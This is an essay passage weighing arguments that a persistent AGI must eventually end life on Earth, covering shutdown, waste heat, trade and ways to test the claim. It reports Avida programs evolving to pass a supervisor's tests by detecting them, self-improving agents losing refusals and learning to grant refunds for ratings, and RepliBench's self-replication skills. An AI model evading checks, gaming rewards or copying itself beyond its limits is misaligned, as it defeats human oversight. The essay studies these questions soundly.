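The convergence claim applies only to an AGI that persists, and one reader of Petillo's essay thought an AGI might foresee its own drift and shut itself down. The reader illustrated this with a story about a villager who loves his neighbours and is bitten by a werewolf. A shaman tells him that at the next full moon he will become a monster, forget who he is and kill everyone in the village, and that nobody will be able to cure or cage him. The reader asked what the villager would do. A reply suggested that he would kill himself, and that a more capable man would first make sure no werewolf could ever bite anyone there again.

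Landry objected that the story assumes what it sets out to prove, that an AGI can be aligned and stay that way. Protecting people means controlling what happens to them, and Landry thinks there are limits on control that no amount of intelligence can remove. An AGI might also work out very quickly that alignment couldn't last, so the period in which it cared about people could be too short to matter. It might then abandon alignment as impossible and pursue something else, such as its own future or better successors.

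The reader answered that Petillo's essay is about what happens *even if* people align an AGI, so it was fair to start with an aligned one. The villager doesn't stay aligned, which is the point of the story. And he can kill himself without controlling the whole world.

The reader makes the stronger argument. Landry's conclusion is supposed to hold whatever goals an AGI starts with, so it must hold for one that starts with good goals. That AGI would need to keep them only until it had understood the danger and acted. Failing at a goal also doesn't usually make someone stop wanting it. A man who learns that he has a deadly infection doesn't stop caring about his family, and may move out to protect them. Landry is right, though, that an AGI that cares about people could also care about other things, and might not give up those other things.

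Ellen's reply in the same discussion is more convincing. Ellen distinguishes between machinery that pursues certain human goals in certain situations and machinery that cares about everything people need, wherever they are, and thinks engineers might build the first kind but not the second. An AGI of the first kind could pick up other aims alongside the original ones, and its instruction to shut down might not work when it discovered its own drift, because that situation would be so unfamiliar. Petillo adds that an AGI that also wanted to stop anyone from building another might have to spread across the world first, and would then be much harder to shut down.

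A similar exchange followed Remmelt Ellen's *the convergent dynamic we missed*. A commenter suggested that an aligned AI could spend far less than 500 years improving the world, for example by teaching people why building AI is dangerous, and then switch itself off. Ellen answered that nobody should bet all life on Earth on an AI developed under commercial competition understanding the argument and then acting on it. That is sensible advice about what people can rely on, but a proof of impossibility has to show that the good outcome cannot happen.

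### AI built to be temporary

People could also plan the shutdown from the start. For example, they could build an AGI that depends on a part that only people can make and that wears out after twenty years. That AGI wouldn't be self-sufficient, so the convergence claim wouldn't cover it. Even at 0.92% a year, the risk over twenty years would be about 17%, which is far too high to accept but far from certain. At 0.01% a year, it would be about 0.2%.

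Jim Rutt, host of The Jim Rutt Show, asked Landry about a similar case, in which people keep AIs out of their own design and supply chains so that people can always switch them off. Landry agreed that this would work for a while, but expected competition to weaken it over time, because companies save money by automating jobs and nobody will pay to train people for work that machines already do. Landry thinks this could happen over two or three generations, too slowly for anyone to notice how much power people had given up.

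Replacing each temporary AI with another would also bring back much of the problem, since Ellen counts all modified versions of the first machinery as the same persistent system. But a series of fresh starts could be much safer than one long run. For the hazard that begins at 0.01% and grows by 1% of itself a year, rebuilding the AI from a trusted design every fifty years would raise the chance of surviving 500 years from 24% to about 94%, if each rebuild returned the hazard to its starting level. The rebuild would also have to undo damage outside the machinery, such as toxins built up in the soil, which a clean copy of the software wouldn't remove.

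### The risks people face without AGI

Any constant yearly risk of extinction makes extinction certain given unlimited time, and this includes the risks people face without AGI. The natural risks seem to be small. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years, and the chance of surviving that long at a risk of 0.01% a year is about one in ten trillion. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases are too recent to have a comparable record.

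Landry said on The Jim Rutt Show that civilisation might well collapse within 50 to 150 years even without AGI. Survivors could build another civilisation, whereas Landry expects AGI to end all life permanently. This difference is a good reason to count only irreversible disasters in the hazard.

An AGI could in principle lower the total risk of extinction. Suppose that without an AGI, people face a 0.05% risk of extinction each year, and that an AGI would cut this to 0.01% but add 0.02% of its own. The chance of surviving 500 years would rise from 78% to 86%. If the AGI instead added 0.92% a year, the chance would be about 1%, even if it removed every other danger.

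People also don't have to decide now. At 0.05% a year, the risk of extinction from other causes would be about 5% over a century. Waiting that long to build an AGI would improve the odds of survival if research in that time reduced the risk from AGI by clearly more than 5 percentage points.

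## Whether machines and living things can share a planet

Landry expects AGI to end all life, and not just civilisation, because of the premise that machines and living things can't thrive in the same conditions. Landry's dialogue "No People as Pets" makes the case for it. As Yen summarises the dialogue in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*, it runs as follows:

1. Silicon machinery needs temperatures, chemicals and materials that kill carbon-based life.
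2. The two can therefore last on one planet only if a barrier separates them.
3. Only the machines could build and maintain this barrier, because people would be too weak to stop them from breaking it.
4. The barrier must never fail. A single gap would let machines through, and they would multiply until no life was left.
5. The machines will maintain the barrier only if people can offer them something in return. People have labour, intelligence and reproduction to trade, and the machines need none of these.
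6. The machines will therefore not maintain the barrier, and life will end.

The argument fails if machines don't have to make the planet unlivable, because nobody would then need a barrier. It also fails if machines could have some reason other than trade to protect people.

### What the hardware needs

Yen writes that carbon compounds mostly react between −100 and 500 °C, and silica between 500 and 3,000 °C. Silica is the main ingredient of sand, and manufacturers refine it into the silicon in computer chips. Hardware takes great heat to make but runs best in the cold. Yen adds that hardware uses a wider range of chemical elements than living things do, and that water and oxygen corrode it.

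Silicon melts at about 1,414 °C, a temperature nobody could survive, but manufacturers melt it in furnaces inside buildings where people work. Only the crucible has to be that hot, and any heat that escapes wastes money. Making things from silica doesn't always require heat either. Diatoms, a common type of algae, build glass shells from silica dissolved in cold seawater.

On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry used chip factories as evidence that machines and people need different surroundings. Dust and moisture ruin chips, so manufacturers keep people out of the cleanest rooms as much as possible and run more and more of the equipment remotely. Landry expects that as technology advances, factories will operate at temperatures and pressures no person could bear.

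People can work in chip factory cleanrooms today if they wear suits, which protect the chips from skin flakes and hair. The rooms are usually kept at about 21 °C, because the machines that print circuits need a steady temperature and this one is convenient. Chipmaking uses some very poisonous gases, such as arsine, but manufacturers keep them in sealed pipes with alarms. Most data centres are also cool enough for a technician to walk around in.

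Future machines might need harsher or milder conditions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of designs for machines that copy themselves, treats the temperature at which copying happens as something a designer can vary. It considers that building diamond structures atom by atom might be too imprecise at room temperature. That would be a reason to cool the workshop, but not the wider environment.

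Ellen calls temperature and pressure misleading examples because machines can measure and control them locally. Ellen worries about the countless other conditions that would benefit hardware and that no control system would track. Even so, a condition that helps hardware inside a building doesn't automatically spread outside it.

The air contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning every living thing on Earth, along with all the organic matter in the soil, would use up less than 1% of it. Paint, or a sealed hall filled with nitrogen, can protect machinery from rust without removing oxygen from the atmosphere.

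Selection among parts would also tend to favour the local solution. Suppose one controller uses 1 unit of resources to dry the air in its own hall and gains 2 units because its equipment lasts longer. Another uses 1,000 units to dry the air of the whole region, which gives every hall there the same 2 units. The second controller will leave fewer copies than its competitors, which gain the same benefit without using any resources. Selection can favour such a controller if its benefits go mainly to its own copies, but that gets harder as the area grows.

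Waste is different, because a part can spread even if the pollution it causes doesn't help it. Chipmakers use some of the "forever chemicals", whose carbon-fluorine bonds hardly any organism can break. Researchers have found such chemicals even in Antarctic snow, where they are of no use to any machine.

Landry made a general version of this point on The Jim Rutt Show, defining something as toxic if it leaves a body with too much or too little of what it needs. Living things recycle the same atoms, while technology moves them in one direction, from mine to product to landfill. Landry concluded that all technology is toxic to some degree and that AGI would be the worst case.

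Much of present industry turns ore into waste in a one-way flow. But machinery that lasted for centuries would use up the richest ores, which would make it worthwhile to recover materials from its own waste. People already melt down most scrapped cars for their steel. If machinery can persist only by recycling its materials, then a one-way flow can't be what makes its persistence lethal, though the recycling could still be large and dirty enough to kill people.

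### Waste heat

Heat is the best physical reason to think that machinery could make the whole Earth unlivable, because no filter or sealed pipe can get rid of it. Almost all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. The planet can lose much of that heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get hotter to radiate more.

The Energy Institute, an industry body, put world energy use in 2023 at about 620 exajoules, an average of roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts. NASA's satellites show that the Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its surface, day and night. That totals about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 6,000 times what people use.

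Suppose energy use grows by 2.3% a year, which is a little faster than its average over the past half-century. The physicist Tom Murphy popularised a calculation with this growth rate in 2011, because it multiplies energy use by about ten every century. The time to reach a given level is

t = ln(level / present use) / ln(1.023).

If energy use grows 2.3% a year, it will reach 1% of absorbed sunlight, which is 60 times present use, in about 180 years (ln 60 / ln 1.023). It will reach 100% in about 383 years (ln 6,000 / ln 1.023).

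The warming figures in the table follow from the law that a body's radiation is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. They leave out feedbacks, such as extra water vapour trapping more heat, which would probably make the warming worse.

| Heat from machinery, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Years at 2.3% growth | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 180 | 0.7 °C |
| 10% | 281 | 7 °C |
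| 100% | 383 | 54 °C |

The heating in the first row is bad but survivable, since it is a bit more than half the heat that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would trap. In the last row, the Earth's average temperature is about 70 °C, and people and nearly all other animals and plants are dead.

This gives Landry's estimate of extinction within 500 years a calculation that arrives at roughly the right century, which it otherwise lacks. It also requires far fewer assumptions than the rest of Landry's argument. The machines don't need to want a hot planet, benefit from one, or be made of silicon, and people could heat the planet in the same way without AGI.

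But the result holds only if energy use keeps growing on Earth. At 1% growth a year, it would take about 410 years to reach the first row and 870 to reach the last. At 10% a year, which self-building machinery might manage, it would take about 43 and 91 years. If growth stopped at ten times present use, the heat added by the machines would stay below 0.2% of the heat from sunlight.

Machinery that ran on sunlight falling on the Earth would add much less heat, because most of that sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but it would run out of room. Land receives an average of about 180 watts of sunlight per square metre. Solar panels that covered all land and turned a fifth of this into electricity would supply about 270 times present energy use. At 2.3% growth a year, energy use would reach that level in under 250 years. The planet might stay fairly cool, but nothing could grow on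 land. The machines would need another source, such as nuclear fusion, to reach the last row of the table.

Growth cannot continue forever. At 2.3% a year, energy use would match the Sun's output in about 1,350 years. So every AGI that persists for long enough must stop growing or slow down enormously. The argument holds only if this happens too late for life on Earth to survive.

Overheating would give the machines themselves a reason to stop, because chips fail when they get too hot and cooling them takes more energy on a hotter planet. A single AGI that planned ahead would probably foresee this. A population of competing machines might not stop, because each would gain from its own energy use while all of them shared the heat. How likely such competition is depends on whether an AGI can control its own parts, so the heat calculation can't settle the question without the argument about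 control.

### The precedent of oxygen

Life has already made the planet's chemistry lethal to much of what lived there. Early life had evolved almost without oxygen. Then cyanobacteria began to use sunlight to split water, which releases oxygen. For perhaps hundreds of millions of years, iron and volcanic gases absorbed the oxygen, but about 2.4 billion years ago it began to build up in the air.

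Oxygen damages cells that have no defences against it, so biologists believe it killed off many kinds of microbe. Microbes leave too few fossils to count the losses. A commenter who debated Ellen thought a machine ecology might displace the biological one in the same way.

The precedent supports Landry on one important point. The cyanobacteria released oxygen as waste, without any plan or any need for an oxygen-rich atmosphere. Nothing else on Earth could stop them, and the change was permanent.

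The rise of oxygen supports Landry less well on the conclusion that AGI would end all life, because this nearest thing to a test case ended with more life. Microbes that live without oxygen survived, and they still thrive in deep mud and in the guts of animals, including people. Other microbes evolved ways to tolerate oxygen and then to use it, which yields far more energy from food and made animals possible.

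Some microbes found refuge when cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, but their survival isn't much comfort to people. People need farms, fresh water and a lot of air, so they couldn't shelter in a speck of mud as a microbe can. The change was also slow enough for microbes to evolve, and people couldn't evolve to breathe something else in a few centuries. If machinery changed the air as cyanobacteria did, people would need a refuge that somebody kept sealed.

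### A barrier that has to be perfect

Sealed refuges are difficult to run. In 1991, eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a greenhouse complex in Arizona with a farm, a forest and a small ocean. Microbes in the soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. Within 16 months the oxygen had fallen from 21% of the air to about 14%, and the managers had to pump more in. The crew was never in great danger, because the air outside was breathable.

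In Landry's argument, the machines' side of the barrier contains poison, which the machines control. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety* gives two reasons why the barrier must be perfect. A gap could let air or water out, or let toxins in. It could also let through a new "species" of machine. That species would have no predators, because nothing alive eats silicon, and it would copy itself until it had used up every atom that living things need.

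The first reason is weak, since a leak that somebody repairs within a day needn't kill anyone. The second assumes that nothing on the living side would respond. In 1950, rats reached the Canadian province of Alberta from the east, and the government set up a control zone along the border. Rats still get in, but inspectors kill them, and after more than seventy years Alberta has no settled rat population.

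An AGI that aimed to keep the barrier could also patrol the living side, with machines at least as capable as the intruders. The risk would then depend on how often an intruder gets through and evades the patrols long enough to take over. That risk might be large or very small, but it isn't the same as the chance of a pinhole.

Yen considers a similar objection, that an AGI would have to keep only a few things within range, such as temperature, for people to survive. Yen replies that, even leaving aside other kinds of poisoning, people have nothing to offer an AGI that would make this worthwhile for it. This reply shifts the argument from what the machines could do to what they would have reason to do.

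### What people could trade

*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety* divides all human trade into physical labour, intelligence and reproduction, and treats every other market as a mixture of these. Like Ellen, Yen expects machines to outdo people at the first two. Machines would have no use for human reproduction because factories would make their parts.

The division leaves out property, which matters in a world full of machines because someone who owns a field or a share in a mine can live on the income without working. But property rights protect people only while somebody enforces them, and the machines would be the strongest party.

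The argument also overlooks comparative advantage, a principle that economists have taught since David Ricardo explained it in 1817. Suppose a machine is better than a person at both of the jobs that need doing:

| | Parts designed in an hour | Solar panels cleaned in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 5 |

The machine and the person can both gain from trade, even though the machine is better at everything. The machine gives up two designs for every panel it cleans, because it could have spent the time designing. The person gives up only a fifth of a design. Suppose they trade one design for one clean panel. After an hour of cleaning, the person can trade for five designs, instead of the one that an hour of designing would have produced. The machine gives up five designs for five clean panels, instead of the ten it would have given up by cleaning them itself.

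Even if machines were better at all work, human work could still have some value to them. Ricardo's principle guarantees that both sides gain from trading, but not that the person can earn enough to eat.

The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that land and converting a fifth of the sunlight would supply about 72 kilowatts. A person needs about 100 watts from food, so the land that feeds one worker could instead power a machine that uses 700 times as much energy. If such a machine can do more than one person's work, which seems certain, whoever controls the land gains more from the machine than from the worker. Nobody has to choose between them while there is land to spare, but when land becomes scarce, its rent rises above anything the worker could pay.

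Horses are the usual example. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts, and no doubt had a comparative advantage in something, but for most owners their work was no longer worth the cost of feed.

Ricardo's principle also applies only if the two sides trade. Unless something stops it, a machine that could take the land has no need to pay for it. Landry's economic conclusion is therefore better than the argument for it. People would probably have something to sell to an AGI, but in a crowded world what they earned might not be enough to live on.

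On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry argued that even the small elite who pay for the machines and benefit from them would eventually lose their place. A ruler who controlled the machines would fear teaching an heir how they worked, because the heir might use the knowledge to seize power, so fewer people would understand the machines with each generation. Real dynasties have often had this problem, but they have also often trained their heirs anyway, so Landry's account of how people lose control is plausible but doesn't prove that they must.

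### Whether protection has to be paid for

People spend a lot of money to keep giant pandas alive because they like them, even though pandas do no work in return. An AGI might similarly protect people because it valued them, whether or not they had anything to trade.

This is why a reader of Yen's summary thought the dialogue only restated the alignment problem. Even if people can't buy protection, engineers might still be able to build an AI whose goal is to protect them.

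Replying in the comments on *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*, Landry set out "the general theory of alignment convergence". An agent needs energy from its surroundings to act on any goal. An aligned AI would have to take enough to keep itself going while leaving people able to get what they need. Landry concludes that alignment depends on metabolism, meaning the way an agent gets and uses energy and materials. Over time, two agents become more closely aligned the more their metabolisms have in common, and drift further apart the more their metabolisms differ. Machines use different sources of energy and many more chemical elements than any living thing, so in Landry's view they must drift away from people.

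The first part of this argument is sensible. An AGI will need energy whatever it values, and if its way of getting that energy is lethal, its values won't prevent the deaths. Creatures that breathe the same air also have a common interest in keeping it breathable.

The theory itself is hard to believe. Soldiers in opposing armies have the same metabolism, and they fight over land and food because they need the same things. Ecologists generally expect the fiercest competition between species with the most similar needs. Plants and animals differ much more, yet animals breathe the oxygen that plants release, and plants take in the carbon dioxide that animals breathe out. Two kinds of creature are usually good for each other because they depend on each other, which they can do whether or not they are similar.

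One of Yen's own examples counts against the theory. Asked whether machines with carbon-based chips would be safer, Yen grants that they would be less toxic but says they would still compete with people for resources and might still remove oxygen and water to protect their parts. Yen adds that chimpanzees lost out to people despite being very like them biologically. If creatures threaten each other both when they are similar and want the same things and when they are different and want different things, then the argument doesn't depend on metabolism. In both cases the danger comes from a stronger population that keeps growing.

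Carbon-based hardware therefore isn't much of a solution. But if most of the danger would remain after changing what machines are made of, the conflict between silicon and carbon can't be its main source.

### Space, symbiosis and restraint

The commenter who debated Ellen pointed out that machines have the rest of the solar system to live in. Space suits them because it has no oxygen or water vapour to corrode metal, and a solar panel in the right orbit is always in sunlight. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so machines that left it alone would give up almost none of the available solar energy.

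Ellen answered that this is like suggesting an invasive species in Australia could decide to move to another island. A population doesn't decide anything. If some machines left, others would stay, because staying takes fewer resources, and a few more decades of their presence would be enough to end human civilisation.

That is a good answer to anybody who thinks machines would leave of their own accord. It is less convincing against an AGI that deliberately moved its heavy industry into orbit and policed the machines left on Earth, since those machines would then have to get past the ones policing them. Ellen doesn't think any AGI could police its parts well enough, so this disagreement is also about control.

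Yudkowsky raised a different problem in 2024. He wrote that expecting a superintelligence to leave the Earth its small share of sunlight is like expecting Bernard Arnault, one of the richest people in the world, to hand over $77 because he has $170 billion. The sum is trivial to him, but he has no reason to give it to a stranger. The comparison holds for an AGI that is indifferent to people, but one that cared about them even a little would have good reason to spare the sunlight, because it would give up so little.

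Symbiosis is another possibility, and it has a precedent. Well over a billion years ago, a bacterium that could use oxygen came to live inside another cell. Its descendants are the mitochondria that supply nearly all animals and plants with energy. The two organisms were very different, but they became so dependent on each other that neither could live alone.

Ellen objects that both partners were organic, so past mergers between living things tell us little about mergers with machines. People might join their bodies to machines for a while, but the organic parts would perform worse than the mechanical ones and selection would remove them. Another commenter disputed this, arguing that mixed systems often work better than uniform ones, as when AI developers combine different types of chip, and that some AIs might want to experience the world as a person or a squirrel does, though nobody knows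 whether they would. But symbiosis would protect people only if machines kept needing something that only living things could supply, and self-sufficient machinery by definition needs no such thing to survive.

The commenter's best example was cattle in India. Most Hindus don't eat beef, and most Indian states restrict the slaughter of cows, even though people are hungry. A more intelligent species has held back from exploiting a weaker one for many centuries, which seems to show that a culture can resist a material incentive.

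Ellen replied that a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms, and that cows need almost the same surroundings as people, so whatever keeps people alive tends to keep cows alive too. Ellen added that Indians milk their cows, and some slaughter and export them. A person who eats a cow also doesn't keep growing, whereas machinery that consumed an ecosystem could. Ellen argued that people would be safe only if virtually every machine showed restraint.

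The point about milk is fair, and another participant added that sacred cows help poor families, who can let a cow graze on land they don't own. Restraint toward cows may be partly useful, so it is weak evidence about restraint that brings no benefit.

But the argument about evolutionary time doesn't support Ellen's prediction of extinction within 500 years. A custom that lasted as long as the protection of cows in India would outlast that deadline several times over. The example also shows that restraint doesn't have to be universal. Some people in India do kill cows, but the country still has nearly 200 million cattle because the killing is limited and cows reproduce. Minimal safety could likewise hold despite some violations, as long as other machines stopped the offenders before the damage became irreversible. But if one offender could multiply without limit, Ellen would be right that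 nearly perfect restraint is necessary.

### Lovelock's reason to keep life

James Lovelock, who proposed that living things help to regulate the Earth's climate, thought that intelligent machines would need them to keep doing so. In *Novacene* (2019), he expected electronic beings to replace people as the most intelligent creatures on Earth, and to regard people much as people regard plants. But he didn't expect a war, because the new beings would also be in trouble on a planet that overheated, and so would want life to carry on. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and in his view living things have kept the Earth cool, mainly by taking carbon dioxide out of the air.

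A cool Earth with liquid oceans is good for running computers, which contradicts the premise that machines and living things need different planets. At the level of the whole planet, their needs may overlap quite a lot.

Lovelock's advice is weaker as a reason to expect protection. The Sun brightens by only about 1% every hundred million years, so machines could do without life's help for a very long time. They might also find another way to cool the planet, such as putting shades in orbit. If they did rely on living things to remove carbon dioxide, they would need forests, plankton and soil microbes, but not people, who currently make the task harder. Machines could therefore follow Lovelock's advice without keeping any humans alive.

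## What evidence would support or refute the claim

Nobody has built a self-sufficient AGI, so evidence has to come from proofs, designs, simulations, or existing systems that resemble one in some way. What counts as evidence also depends on which of the three claims is in question.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | A checked theorem whose premises hold for real machines | A method that correctly certifies every AGI |
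| Uncontainability | An argument that puts the long-run risk of every design above any acceptable bound | One design whose long-run risk people can show to be below such a bound |
| Convergence | An argument that the yearly hazards of every design add up without limit | One design with some chance of never causing extinction |

The no-guarantee claim is the closest to settled, because results like Rice's theorem already establish it for idealised computers. One counterexample would refute either of the two stronger claims, even if it were a system far too dangerous to build. An AGI whose risk of causing extinction levelled off at 30%, as in the earlier example, would refute the convergence claim.

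A computer could check the derivation of an impossibility theorem, as one did for the five-state machines. But it couldn't check a premise like "every self-sufficient AGI contains harmful variants that no inspection can detect". People would have to defend that with measurements, as physicists did for the conservation of energy. Simulations and observations can show that a premise fails in a case where it ought to hold, but they can't confirm a claim about every possible AGI.

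### Why building one is a poor test

The most direct test would be to build a self-sufficient AGI and wait. If Landry and Ellen are right, this would eventually kill everyone, and no one would be left to learn from the result. Engineers usually learn from failures and try again, but *AGI Ruin* is based on the fear that they won't be able to do this with alignment.

A disaster wouldn't confirm the convergence claim either. It would show that one design failed, perhaps because its builders gave it a bad goal, and another design might have worked.

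A long record without disaster would prove little about an AGI's long-term safety. Suppose an AGI runs for a century without causing a disaster, and its chance of causing one is the same every year. That yearly chance is then unlikely to be 3%, since an AGI that dangerous would have had only a 5% chance of avoiding disaster for so long. But the safe century barely helps to distinguish a yearly chance of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, because most AGIs with either level of risk would have avoided disaster for that long.

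A record of safe operation is even less help if the hazard might be growing. Suppose a design is equally likely to have a constant hazard of 0.01% a year or one that starts at 0.01% and grows by 1% of its current value each year. After a safe century, the probability that the hazard is growing falls only from 50% to about 49.8%. Yet the chance of avoiding disaster for the first 500 years is 95% with the constant hazard and 24% with the growing one.

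### Evolution inside a computer

Researchers can study selection more safely through digital evolution, in which short programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for memory and processing time. In 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray started one such system, Tierra, with a single program of 80 instructions. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared. They lacked copying code and used their neighbours', much as Ellen expects new variants to exploit the abilities of an AGI.

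In a later system called Avida, the computer scientist Charles Ofria ended up testing whether a supervisor could counteract selection. He wanted to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system tested the mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, 2018).

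The programs sped up anyway. They had evolved to stop copying when they received Ofria's test inputs, so they passed the test. He then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, but some programs evolved to use their faster methods only part of the time, and some of those passed by luck. He finally stopped this by tracking each line of programs in its normal environment and removing any program that was about to outpace its ancestors.

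This case gives each side some support. Selection favored programs that exploited gaps in the inspection that Ofria hadn't thought of, even though no program planned to deceive him. But he solved the problem once he directly measured the effect he cared about, as an AGI would do if it monitored the air and water as well as its own parts. Unlike an AGI, however, he could see everything in that world, and none of its programs could change him.

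A better experiment would put the supervisor inside the world and build it from programs that also copy themselves with errors. Some variants would have a small copying advantage and a harmful side effect, such as using up a resource that a separate, protected population needs. The experimenters would measure the smallest share of the computer's processing time that the supervisor needs to keep the protected population alive, then repeat the test in larger and more complicated worlds.

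Landry and Ellen expect the gap between control and selection to widen as a system grows. If the supervisor needed 2% of the processing time in a small world, 10% in a world ten times larger and 50% in a world a hundred times larger, that would be real evidence for this, because the next tenfold increase would probably require more control than the computer could supply. If the share stayed near 2%, their premise would look much weaker. The hashiness model might eventually predict which result to expect.

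A simulated world contains only the effects that its programmers put there, so it is a poor guide to harms like the damage from CFCs, which nobody foresaw. Researchers could reduce this problem by having one team build the world and another design the supervisor without seeing the first team's code. Even so, a simulation of this kind could test only the premise about control, not whether machines and living things need different conditions.

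### Faults in software that changes itself

Some AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, save skills to a shared library. In another test, researchers could add a harmless, labelled fault to one of these skills and count how often other agents copied the fault and how often inspectors removed it. The measured rates would replace the invented ones in the earlier inspection example.

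The closest existing work, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), tested what happens to an agent's safety as it improves itself. It looked at changes to the language model the agent runs on, its memory of past tasks, its tools, and the order of steps in its work.

In one experiment, an agent using the coding model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. With these strategies in its memory, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In another experiment, a program spent 20 rounds rearranging an agent's steps to make it better at coding, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new arrangement, which produced three answers and combined them, looked harmless. But the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request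 was often the most harmful one.

The tool experiments show how a fault can spread through reuse. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task for which they might write a tool, then a similar task in which a careless tool would be dangerous. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, the agents acted unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time on average. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The same code became unsafe there because it left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

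The closest analogue to the kind of selection Landry and Ellen describe occurred in a simulated customer service job. The agent behaved safely for about 60 rounds, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before the decline, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned that refunds lead to high ratings. Nobody wanted it to give money away, but the habit survived because the ratings rewarded it.

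These results are good evidence that unsafe changes arise and persist when people reward an agent only for doing its tasks well. They are much less informative about whether control can keep up, because the controls were weak. In most of the experiments, the improvement process did not reward safety. When Shao and colleagues added one short instruction telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, but the agent was still far less safe than it had been at the start.

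Removing the memories altogether worked better in a different test. Seven models received memories, written by the researchers, in which questionable shortcuts had earned high ratings. The models acted against the interests of users or their employers in 71.8% of cases on average, and in 51.4% with a similar instruction about treating memories as references. Without the memories, none of the models acted this way. An agent that wiped its memory every time would learn nothing from experience, so the useful experiment would test how much memory an agent can keep while staying safe.

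### Agents that learn only from each other

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) claim to prove that safety must decay in any society of AI agents that keeps improving itself while completely isolated. "Isolated" means that the agents receive no new information about human standards after they start.

Suppose I(t) is the amount of information about those standards that the agents contain after t rounds of learning. With no new information coming in, a standard theorem gives

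I(t + 1) ≤ I(t).

The agents can't learn more about human standards than they knew at the start. But they can still know just as much later, so the theorem doesn't prove that they must forget anything. If they kept an untouched copy of their first version, it would still contain all of the original information.

The predicted decay therefore needs further assumptions. Wang and colleagues assume that the agents train only on a limited sample of their own outputs, and that a kind of behaviour becomes rarer if neither it nor anything similar appears in the sample. For example, if agents produce a certain safe response once in a thousand outputs and train on a thousand outputs a round, the response is missing from the sample in about 37% of rounds. Rare but important behaviour could plausibly disappear this way. But the formal result is that isolated systems "typically" degrade once parts of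 their safe behaviour have become this rare, which is weaker than the paper's claim of impossibility.

Wang and colleagues ran two kinds of self-improving system for 20 rounds, both using the small language model Qwen3-8B. In one, an agent wrote questions and another learned by answering them. In the other, agents talked to each other and saved summaries. Both systems became less truthful and easier to trick into answering harmful requests. In the system that learned from questions, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The starting figure was high because the researchers used an attack designed to defeat the model's safety training.

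The paper also describes posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents invented a lobster religion called Crustafarianism and added details to a plan for destroying civilisation. These posts are weaker evidence because people set up the agents and choose their instructions, so Moltbook isn't isolated from human influence, and because a few striking posts can't show a trend. One agent answered a call to overthrow humanity by repeatedly praising its "insightful architecture". This could be a sign of decay, but it could just as easily come from a badly written bot.

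Wang and colleagues suggest several remedies, including outside checks on what the agents learn and regular returns to a safe earlier version, but they don't test them. If the remedies worked, the result would be a limit only on systems that nobody corrects, which is weaker than the convergence claim. A self-sufficient AGI also wouldn't need to be isolated from outside information. Minimal safety depends on things like the temperature and the oxygen in the air, and an AGI could keep measuring those for centuries without anybody teaching it.

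### Whether AI can copy itself

RepliBench, a test from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers some of the skills an AI would need to spread across the internet on its own. These are getting hold of a model's files, obtaining money and computing power, copying the model onto new computers, and keeping access to them. One task is to get past a bank's identity checks.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 tasks. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install copies of themselves and keep them running. AISI thought these models were unlikely to replicate in the real world, and it had no evidence of any model trying to do so spontaneously. Models have improved a lot since then, so those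 scores are probably out of date.

An AI would have to complete several stages without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all of them in about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴). The test tasks are also simpler than their real equivalents. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't mean a model could replicate successfully or would try to.

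For Landry and Ellen's argument, the larger gap is physical. An AI that copied itself onto a thousand rented servers could be very dangerous, but it wouldn't be self-sufficient, because people would still make and power the servers. A better measure of machinery's self-sufficiency would be how long a mine, a power station or a chip factory could keep running with nobody inside and no deliveries from factories that employ people.

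The tests also measure only what a system can do, while selection depends on what happens to its copies. To study selection, researchers would need to release a replicating program on a closed network and track whether the copies changed and whether those that escaped oversight became more common. The network would have to be closed because this is one of the few experiments here that could go badly wrong.

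### The calculation about the atmosphere

Physicists once ruled out a global catastrophe mostly by calculation. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy released would heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction until the atmosphere burned up.

Such a fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from nuclear reactions than it loses. A 1946 report from the Los Alamos laboratory compared the rates of energy gain and loss over a wide range of temperatures. Where its three writers were unsure, they chose the assumption that made the danger look worse. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react much more readily than was likely. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that losses to radiation "always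 overcompensate the gains due to the reactions".

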